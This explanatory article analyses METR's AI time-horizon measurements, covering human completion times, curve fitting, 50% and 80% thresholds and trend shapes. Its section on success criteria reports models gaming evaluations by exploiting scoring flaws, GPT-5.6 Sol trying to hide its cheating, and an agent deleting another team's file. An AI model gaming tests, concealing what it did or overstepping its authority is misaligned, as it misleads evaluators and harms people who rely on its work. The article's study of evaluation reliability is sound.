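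The November update also includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that models improved on this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than practical usefulness.

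Two verbal ratings a year apart indicate the direction of progress but not its rate. "Borderline above the bar" could be one doubling or five beyond "clearly below the bar", so the results can't be placed on the same chart as the 3.6-month trend. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

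## Human completion times: a large error that barely moves the doubling time

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times behind it, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The growth rate is much less sensitive to such errors, because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that differs between short and long tasks does change the growth rate, and METR has timed people on very few of its longest tasks.

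### How a task gets its length

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and records how long they take. They average about five years of relevant experience and know the field, but not the particular task. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench.

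About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow time than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. METR calculates that ordinary averages would make its task lengths about 25% longer. For the RE-Bench problems, METR instead sets the length at eight hours, and a model has to match the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

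If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Such estimates covered 21 tasks in the original suite and are most common among tasks of eight hours or more. METR had human times for six of the 14 tasks of that length in the original suite, but for only five of the 31 in the enlarged one.

Cost is a large part of the problem. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

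### The November 2026 re-analysis

METR's calculation treats each human completion time as exact. In a re-analysis, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and doubling times, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical spread between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but moved doubling times by less than 10%.

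Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that, and METR's method discards that evidence. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. It agrees that counting them would make its task lengths longer, which would raise models' horizons even if the models solved no additional tasks.

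Even this correction has little effect on growth. If the 28% applied to the oldest models and the 47% to the newest, the newest would gain an extra 0.2 doublings. The measured horizon rose by 6.5 doublings between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so growth over that period would be only 3% faster.

### Why most errors cancel

A model's fitted chance of success depends on the ratio of its horizon to the task's length. If every task length is overestimated by the same factor, the fitted success rates stay the same and each model's horizon is overestimated by that factor too. The doubling time therefore does not change. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days per doubling would shift the forecast date for any fixed horizon by about five months.

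Random errors matter little for a different reason. They make some task lengths too long and others too short, so they tend to cancel out. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread in human times, and METR describes the effect on the results as minimal.

An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose the relation is

measured length = c · (true length)^g

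If each estimated task length is a constant c times the true length raised to the power g, the measured growth rate of the horizon is g times the true rate, and c has no effect on it. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the estimates were accurate for the shortest tasks and the error grew steadily to a factor of two for the longest, the measured range would be 14.3 doublings. That would make g about 1.075, so growth would look 7.5% too fast. METR therefore argues that even errors correlated with task length would not affect the doubling time much.

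The argument is weaker for recent trends if the error affects only the long tasks for which METR has few timings. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Between February and November 2025, the frontier horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 2.4 doublings. If overestimated task lengths had doubled the Opus figure but not the Sonnet one, the real rise would be 1.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be 6.4 months instead of 3.7. This is an extreme case, because many of the tasks that determine Opus 4.5's horizon are shorter than eight hours. Still, a factor-of-two error that changes the long-run growth rate by 7.5% could change a nine-month trend by far more.

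### Stronger people on harder tasks

If METR tends to give harder tasks to stronger people, it will underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, which might change the doubling time.

Two invented tasks show the effect. An ordinary contractor needs one hour for task A and 16 hours for task B, and a stronger contractor needs half as long for each. One model has a horizon equal to the length of A, and a model released a year later has a horizon equal to the length of B.

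| People timed | Length of A | Length of B | Measured rise | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contractor on both | 1 h | 16 h | 4 doublings | 3.0 months |
| Stronger contractor on both | 30 min | 8 h | 4 doublings | 3.0 months |
| Ordinary on A, stronger on B | 1 h | 8 h | 3 doublings | 4.0 months |
| Stronger on A, ordinary on B | 30 min | 16 h | 5 doublings | 2.4 months |

Timing stronger people on both tasks halves both horizons but doesn't change the doubling time, while timing them only on the harder task makes progress look slower than it was. In METR's data, the same twofold difference in speed would matter less because the horizon rose further. If it halved Opus 4.5's measured horizon and didn't affect GPT-4's, correcting for it would increase the rise from 6.5 doublings to 7.5 and shorten the doubling time from 131 days to about 114.

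The same bias can arise even if METR assigns people at random. Nearly everyone succeeds on the very short tasks, so nearly everyone's time counts, but about half the attempts at the longer ones fail. If weaker people fail more often, the times that count on those tasks come mostly from stronger people. Counting failures corrects some of this, but doesn't show whether the people who attempted the hard tasks were stronger to begin with. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

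### Noise and the most capable models

In March 2026, METR estimated how noisy its task lengths are by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with times that METR collected later. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. If errors are independent, the geometric mean of four timings should be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length about 80% of the time. For tasks that nobody has completed, METR has only the estimate.

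Although this noise is random, it inflates the measured horizons of models near the top of the suite, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated. For example, if 12-hour tasks are more common than 48-hour tasks, a task listed at 24 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 12-hour task than an underestimated 48-hour one. A strong model that solves the 12-hour task gets credit for 24 hours of work. Weaker models would fail the task at either length, so the error hardly affects their horizons.

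In the simpler of its two corrections, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that gross overestimates of completion times for the longest tasks are not the main reason for the high figures.

The other correction, known as SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds even more noise to the task lengths and measures how much the horizons change. METR repeated this at several noise levels, with 200 simulated datasets at each, and fitted the curve

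horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, and k is the fitted rate of change. Setting λ to −1 extends the curve back to a hypothetical dataset with no noise. This correction reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. With three other success curves, the corrected horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

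The agreement among the four results makes the correction look more certain than it is, because all four extrapolate beyond the data and rely on the same assumptions about the noise. In the simulations, doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR roughly estimates a 30% reduction for frontier models but can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

The correction made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so the noise makes recent growth look too fast. Timing stronger people on harder tasks biases the trend the other way. The size of the noise's effect depends on the period. A trend line through Opus 4.6 and the seven models with both an old and a new horizon in METR's January comparison table gives a doubling time of 133 days. Lowering only Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes lengthens that to 137 days. If the line starts in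 2025, the same change lengthens the doubling time from 107 days to 125. Correcting Opus 4.5 downward as well would lengthen both doubling times further.

### Whose time counts

METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take capable people who are new to them. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If they were twice as fast on every task, using their times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

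Knowing the code can affect completion times much more than general skill does. Kwa and colleagues timed different groups on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. On work like this, a two-hour horizon in contractor time equals 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. If horizons double every 131 days and the gap stays constant, models will reach any given horizon in maintainer time 10 to 18 months after they reach it in contractor time.

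The gap between contractors and maintainers may change with task length. The LessWrong post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that tasks of up to about an hour may be too short for people to benefit much from what they learn along the way. On longer tasks, contractors would then gradually catch up with maintainers. If the gap were fivefold on task A in the table and 2.5-fold on task B, the doubling time would be 3.0 months in contractor time but 2.4 months in maintainer time. If the gap instead doubled from A to B, the doubling time would be 4.0 months in maintainer time. A company that wants to know when AI can replace its experienced maintainers would need to time them on tasks of many lengths, because multiplying METR's horizons by a constant could give the wrong growth rate.

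For very long projects, the choice to time one person is debatable. Cotra argues that people can hardly divide a one-hour task among several workers, but can often divide a month-long one. She reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of a task's difficulty. Measuring team time would shorten long tasks but barely change short ones. If a model's horizon grew from one hour to 128 hours of one person's time in 21 months, that would be seven doublings, or one every 3.0 months. If a team could do the 128-hour task in 32 hours, the same progress would be five doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

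## Success thresholds and fitted curves: 50%, 80% and the shape between them

In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Its 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for earlier models. Part of that gap comes from how METR fits its success curves. Over several years the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate, but over periods of a year or less their doubling times can differ widely.

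### The half-life model

A much smaller gap would follow from the model that Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work in a task, however far it has already got. Its success rate then falls with task length the way a radioactive substance decays:

p = 2^(−t/h)

As before, t is the human completion time and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the chance of success is p when t = h · ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours. The 90% horizon would be about one seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

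The model makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and an agent that fails one step can't recover. It fitted METR's early results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the results of a re-analysis that used a Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter k:

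p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the half-life model when k = 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

The falling risk may be a property of the task suite rather than of how agents work. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate drops to 80% at 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that a single half-life would give. On longer tasks, most of the remaining successes come from the easier half, so the failure rate seems to fall. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can always produce a logistic success curve with β no greater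 than 1. When Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations, no model showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls within a task. That test relies on assumptions the data can't confirm, but the half-life model could still be right about individual tasks.

### How easy tasks stretch the horizon

Differences between tasks can widen the gap between the two horizons, but METR found that the fitting method also widens it. METR chooses h and β to make the observed results as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing a total penalty. Each run adds minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual outcome. A failure adds 0.7 where the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 where it predicted 99.9%.

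Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes. To reduce the penalty for these failures, the fitting program has to predict a lower success rate on easy tasks. The curve has only one steepness parameter, so the program flattens all of it.

A flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon, all else being equal. For a strong model it also has a longer 50% horizon, because a logistic fit must match the model's average success rate over the whole suite. Nearly all of METR's tasks are shorter than 12 hours, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on them, so the curve has to shift towards longer tasks to keep the average the same. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little evidence constrains the far end of the curve.

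METR showed the size of this effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from ten to about four, close to the half-life model's ratio of three.

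In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve. The 80% horizon therefore doesn't independently measure a model's reliability on short tasks. METR calls it "kind of an afterthought" in the original design and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

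Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially when METR changed the results on short tasks, probably because it was closest to the upper limit of the suite. So occasional failures on easy tasks raised the newest point on the 50% trend but hardly affected the older ones.

### A correction that lowered the newest horizons

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also contained a deliberate penalty on steep curves. Instead of maximising only the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the curve makes the results, it maximised

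10 × log-likelihood − β²

Statisticians call such a penalty regularization and often use it to prevent extreme estimates. METR describes its use here as a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which affected strong and weak models differently.

The flatter curve made a strong model's 50% horizon too long, for the reason that applies to Opus 4.6, and a weak model's horizon too short. Most tasks in the suite are too long for a weak model, and a flatter curve predicts too many successes on them, so the program shifts the curve towards shorter tasks. The two errors together made progress look too fast.

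Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, and changed those of earlier models less. Horizons had risen by 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, growth was 5% slower than it had seemed, and a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to 138. The same cut would remove 13% of the growth over the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. METR published its doubling times of 131 and 89 days in January, before the correction.

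The penalty had also lowered 80% horizons for all models, especially earlier ones, so removing it flattened the 80% trend too.

### Other curves through the same results

After fixing this error, METR tried other ways of fitting the success rates. Some keep the logistic curve but change one assumption, such as giving all models the same steepness or capping predicted success at 99.5% to allow for occasional careless failures. Others use the Weibull curve or make almost no assumption about the shape. The table shows four results for Opus 4.6. All the horizons except the 11 hours 59 minutes are approximate, because they were worked back from estimates that METR had corrected for noise in the human times.

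| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own steepness | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 times |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 9 times |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 10 times |
| Logistic, shared steepness | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 5 times |

Across the alternatives that METR considers reasonable, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. These changes generally stay within METR's very wide confidence intervals. But most go in the same direction at each threshold, so METR's standard curve probably overstates the newest models' 50% horizons and understates their 80% horizons.

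To compare the curves, METR withheld one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the withheld results. The logistic curve with a shared steepness did best on both of METR's measures of error. Estimating the steepness separately for each model evidently adds more noise than information, so 8 hours 20 minutes is a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than 12 hours, at least on this suite.

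Replacing 12 hours with 8 hours 20 minutes, with the other horizons unchanged, lengthens the doubling time from 133 days to 136 for the eight models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 used in earlier comparisons. If the line starts in 2025, the doubling time lengthens from 107 days to 121. A full refit would also change the other horizons, though METR found them generally less sensitive to the choice of curve.

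### When the two doubling times must agree

Going from 50% to 80% success shortens each model's horizon by 2/β doublings. The 50% and 80% horizons therefore have the same doubling time, apart from chance variation, if β does not tend to rise or fall with release date. The match is exact under the half-life model, where the step is always 1.6 doublings, and under a Weibull curve with the same k for every model. It is also exact if the evaluator fits one shared β, so the evaluator can't use that fit to test whether reliability is improving more slowly than the 50% horizon.

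When each model's curve has its own slope, the 50% and 80% trends can differ greatly over short periods. Zhao estimates that the 80% horizon is 2.2 doublings below the 50% horizon for o3 and 3.3 doublings below it for Opus 4.6. Between these models, the 50% horizon doubled every 5.5 months, while the 80% horizon rose by only 0.7 doublings in ten months, a doubling time of over 13 months.

Readers noticed the same split on METR's charts. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a LessWrong post about the faster trend, one reader pointed out that despite the excitement over Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, its 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. Another commented that the two horizons had previously moved together. Reliability may have lagged behind, but a fitted curve that is too flat would also produce this split by raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80%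 one.

There is much less disagreement over longer periods. The table includes a re-analysis of 18 models by Gulyas (2026), *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*. The re-analysis also uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises with task length.

| Analysis | Models released | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, logistic | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 204 days |
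| Gulyas, logistic | March 2023 to December 2025 | 121 days | 121 days |
| Gulyas, isotonic | March 2023 to December 2025 | 130 days | 111 days |

In the isotonic fit, the 80% horizon grew faster than the 50% horizon, the reverse of the pattern between o3 and Opus 4.6. Gulyas's horizons for individual models show how this happened.

| Model | Release | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
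| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 59 seconds | 3.7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 3 minutes | 46.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 51 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1.7 hours | 6.2 hours |

From GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview, the 50% horizon grew about thirteenfold and the 80% horizon threefold. From o1-preview to o3, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon grew seventeenfold. An analyst could have reported that reliability was lagging in the first period and improving rapidly in the second.

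### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks offers an explanation. Nguyen and Fithian use item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same answers. The simpler of their two statistical models is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI model's ability, β is the same for all AI models, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Letting f bend revealed the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

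A model's 50% horizon is the task time at which f equals α/β, and its 80% horizon is the time at which f is lower by (log 4)/β. Where f is straight, this fixed difference in difficulty keeps the ratio between the two horizons constant. Across the flat stretch, the same difference produces a much larger ratio. This fits o1-preview, whose 80% and 50% horizons, 3 and 46.5 minutes, lie near the two ends of the stretch. By the time of o3, both horizons were beyond it. The 50% horizon crossed first and the 80% horizon some months later, and each grew unusually fast while crossing.

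The flat stretch can also shorten the doubling time without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose ability rises at a steady rate that doubles the horizon every four months where f has its normal steepness. Where f is a quarter as steep, the same rate doubles the horizon every month, so the horizon grows from 2 minutes to 30 in about four months instead of nearly 16.

Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. They tested both statistical models on families of tasks withheld from the fit, using 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Both did better than the shared-steepness logistic curve on every measure, although many of the differences were small. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's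 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, all three curves are nearly the same.

The overall trend also holds. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled ability α to match METR's chart and plotted it instead of horizons, the points were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than the horizons from the improved fit did. METR's straight-line method may therefore track steadily rising ability better than it tracks task length in hours.

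This distinction will matter more as evaluators add longer tasks, because nobody knows the shape of f beyond about 30 hours. If f has another flat stretch there, measured horizons will rise sharply even if ability isn't improving any faster. If f gets steeper, measured horizons will appear to stall.

### A typical task or a random task

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also starts from item-response theory, but estimates the growth trend at the same time as the abilities and difficulties. In this statistical model, a task's difficulty depends on its human completion time and a random task-specific term. Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones.

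When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success" can mean two things. Moss calls the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty the typical horizon. The marginal horizon is the length at which the model would solve 80% of tasks picked at random. Suppose a model can do every task up to the difficulty of an average four-hour task and none that are harder, and that one standard deviation in difficulty among tasks of equal length is a factor of five. Half of all four-hour tasks are too hard for the model, so its 50% horizon is four hours under either definition. Its typical 80% horizon is also four hours, because it always solves the average task. Its marginal 80% horizon is only about one hour, because that is the length at which 80% of tasks are easy enough for it.

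Moss found a large difference between typical and marginal 80% horizons in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, while METR's original estimate was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

Two METR researchers, Thomas Kwa and Alexander Barry, disputed this in the comments. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks of each length, hard and easy, so its 80% horizon should already be close to a marginal horizon. Moss agreed that METR's figure is not a typical horizon but did not accept that it is a marginal one. Barry had built a separate Bayesian model with the marginal definition and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suggested that Moss's horizons were so short because many task lengths are rough estimates, and Moss's method treats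 errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

Barry's explanation is plausible, and a marginal horizon of under a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks too short. Still, two careful analyses of much the same data give 80% horizons for recent models that differ by more than a factor of ten, far more than reasonable methods differ at 50%. Moss treats the gap as a level effect, because the spread in task difficulty is the same for every AI model and so lowers all the 80% horizons by about the same factor.

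An employer who needs 80% reliability has to wait until the 80% horizon reaches the length of the job. How long that takes after the 50% horizon has reached it depends on the ratio between the two horizons. If horizons double every 131 days and the ratio stays constant, the delay is seven months under the half-life model, ten months with METR's shared-steepness curve, and more than 14 months with the tenfold ratio of Opus 4.6.

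Much useful work needs even higher reliability, and at those levels the estimated horizon depends heavily on which curve is fitted. For Opus 4.6, METR's logistic curve implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while the half-life model implies ten minutes. Ord reports that Weibull curves give 99% horizons one twentieth as long as logistic curves do, and that the data can't show which is right. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

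METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That similarity is evidence that β has not changed much over the long run. It is weaker evidence about the 99% trend, since the success rate on very short tasks could change in ways that a two-parameter curve can't represent.

### Growth shapes that fit equally well

A single doubling time describes the trend only if horizons grow exponentially. Moss compared four shapes for the growth of ability. In the first, ability rises in a straight line, so the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). In the second, a quadratic curve, the doublings speed up. The third is a power law, which can speed up or slow down, and the fourth levels off at a ceiling. All four predicted withheld results about equally well.

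The data can't distinguish a constant doubling time from a shortening one. If the doubling time shortens from five months to four over a two-year sample, the best straight line through the logarithms of the horizons has a constant doubling time of 4.4 months and is never more than about 7% away from the true horizons. METR's intervals for individual models often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could detect a 7% error. Yet if the speed-up continues at the same pace, the true horizon three years after the end of the sample will be five times what the line predicts. In Moss's analysis, the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the straight line does.

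Older models provide a longer baseline. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a constant gain in hours per year or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kwa also suggested that data going back to GPT-2 would favour either exponential growth or a power law that speeds up slightly. But when Moss added the older results, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, and the trend bent around mid-2024 in a way that no single smooth curve followed closely.

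Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range Moss had assumed before looking at the data, so METR's results contain almost no information about whether or when this would happen.

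## What counts as success: automatic tests, human reviewers and work inside AI companies

Most AI tests use a program to check whether a model has succeeded. Software maintainers, or the researchers who asked for the work, accept far less of it than these programs do. A stricter standard can shorten time horizons by a factor of ten or more, but the evidence that it also slows their growth is weak.

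### Runs that pass by cheating

A model can pass an automatic test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or finding an answer that the evaluator meant to hide. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. It normally counts a run that breaks the rules as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

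In June 2026, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this rule. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. The table shows the 50% horizon under three rules, with intervals from a summary by Tabbit.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
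| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The Decoder reports that METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. Counting the cheating runs as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out is too generous if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because that removes tasks it would have failed. Counting them as successes mixes skill at the task with skill at defeating the test.

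Some arithmetic shows how the third figure can get so large. Suppose a model cheats successfully on a share c of the runs it would otherwise fail. If its honest success rate is p, its measured rate is

p + c(1 − p)

This reaches one half where p = (0.5 − c)/(1 − c). With a steepness β of 0.8, the 50% horizon becomes 2.3 times as long when c is 24% and 23 times as long when c is 46%, so nearly doubling the cheating rate can lengthen the horizon about tenfold. When c reaches 50%, the horizon can't be measured, because the model passes at least half the tasks of any length.

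The two factors are close to those for two OpenAI models. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a horizon of about 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours if cheating counted as success, according to an AI-written news report by Smith. GPT-5.6 Sol followed just under four months later. In that time the horizon doubled once if cheating counts as failure, but more than four times, or more than once a month, if it counts as success.

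Over a longer period, the effect on the trend depends on which models cheat. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

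These differences in cheating depend more on the developer than on the date. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen within a week of each other in November, yet Astra had the lowest cheating rate on its test and Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs. Cheating can change a trend's slope only if it becomes more or less common in successive frontier models, and there are hints of both among OpenAI's. GPT-5.6 Sol had METR's highest recorded cheating rate in June, five months before Astra's low rate on Gray Swan's test. If METR counted cheating as success, its trend might rise sharply in mid-2026 and then fall back without any such change in ability.

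However, Gray Swan's rates can't replace METR's own checks, because Gray Swan's definition also covers an agent that oversteps its authority, such as one that freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using. A scoring program might not reward that.

Evaluators can count cheating as failure only when they notice it. AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide what it had done. If newer models hide cheating better than older ones did, more of their false successes will stay in the data, and the trend will look steeper than it is.

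Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. NIST, the US government's standards institute, objects to an agent using information it wouldn't have in the real setting the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a bug may search the web, but won't find a fix that nobody has written yet.

### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Code that passes automatic tests without cheating may still not be usable. SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the same open-source projects as its 500 problems. OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. They can also be too lenient, since a program can't easily judge whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions.

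To measure the second problem, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models, released between June 2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 SWE-bench problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

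Nearly all the patches had passed the automatic tests, and METR assumed that maintainers would reject any that had not. To check this, it also gave maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution to only one of those problems.

Maintainers don't always agree about which patches are good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a score of 100% means the model did as well as the human patches. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score.

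It is much less clear whether the gap grew. The last column of the table shows how much more slowly the acceptance rate rose than the test score, with the standard error in brackets.

| Comparison | Average gap, points | Slower growth, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5, which did not lead when released | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Without the adjustment for human patches | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
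| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |

METR calls the evidence for slower growth weak. Dropping one model more than halves the difference in growth, and on scikit-learn the gap narrowed instead of widening.

The gap in percentage points between test scores and acceptance rates can grow even if maintainers don't reject a larger share of newer models' passing patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 32% of the 95 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 66%. If maintainers had accepted half of each model's passing patches, the gap would have grown from 16 to 33 points. A straight line through the five test scores rises by 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant share of passing patches, set to match the average gap, the acceptance rate would have risen 12 points a year more slowly than the test score. The measured difference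 was 9.6 points a year, so maintainers, if anything, accepted a slightly larger share of the newer models' passing patches.

A constant acceptance share has a large level effect on time horizons. The average test score was 56% and the average adjusted acceptance rate was 32%, so maintainers accepted about 57% of what passed. If that share is the same at every task length, a model has to pass the tests 88% of the time to have half its work accepted. With β = 0.8, this shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 13, which is nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. No model would have an 80% horizon, because maintainers would accept at most 57% of its work.

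This factor is not a fixed limit on the models, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards. The most recent Anthropic model in the study improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker. Other features of the study favoured the models. For example, maintainers normally require tests, but METR asked them to overlook missing ones.

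### The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

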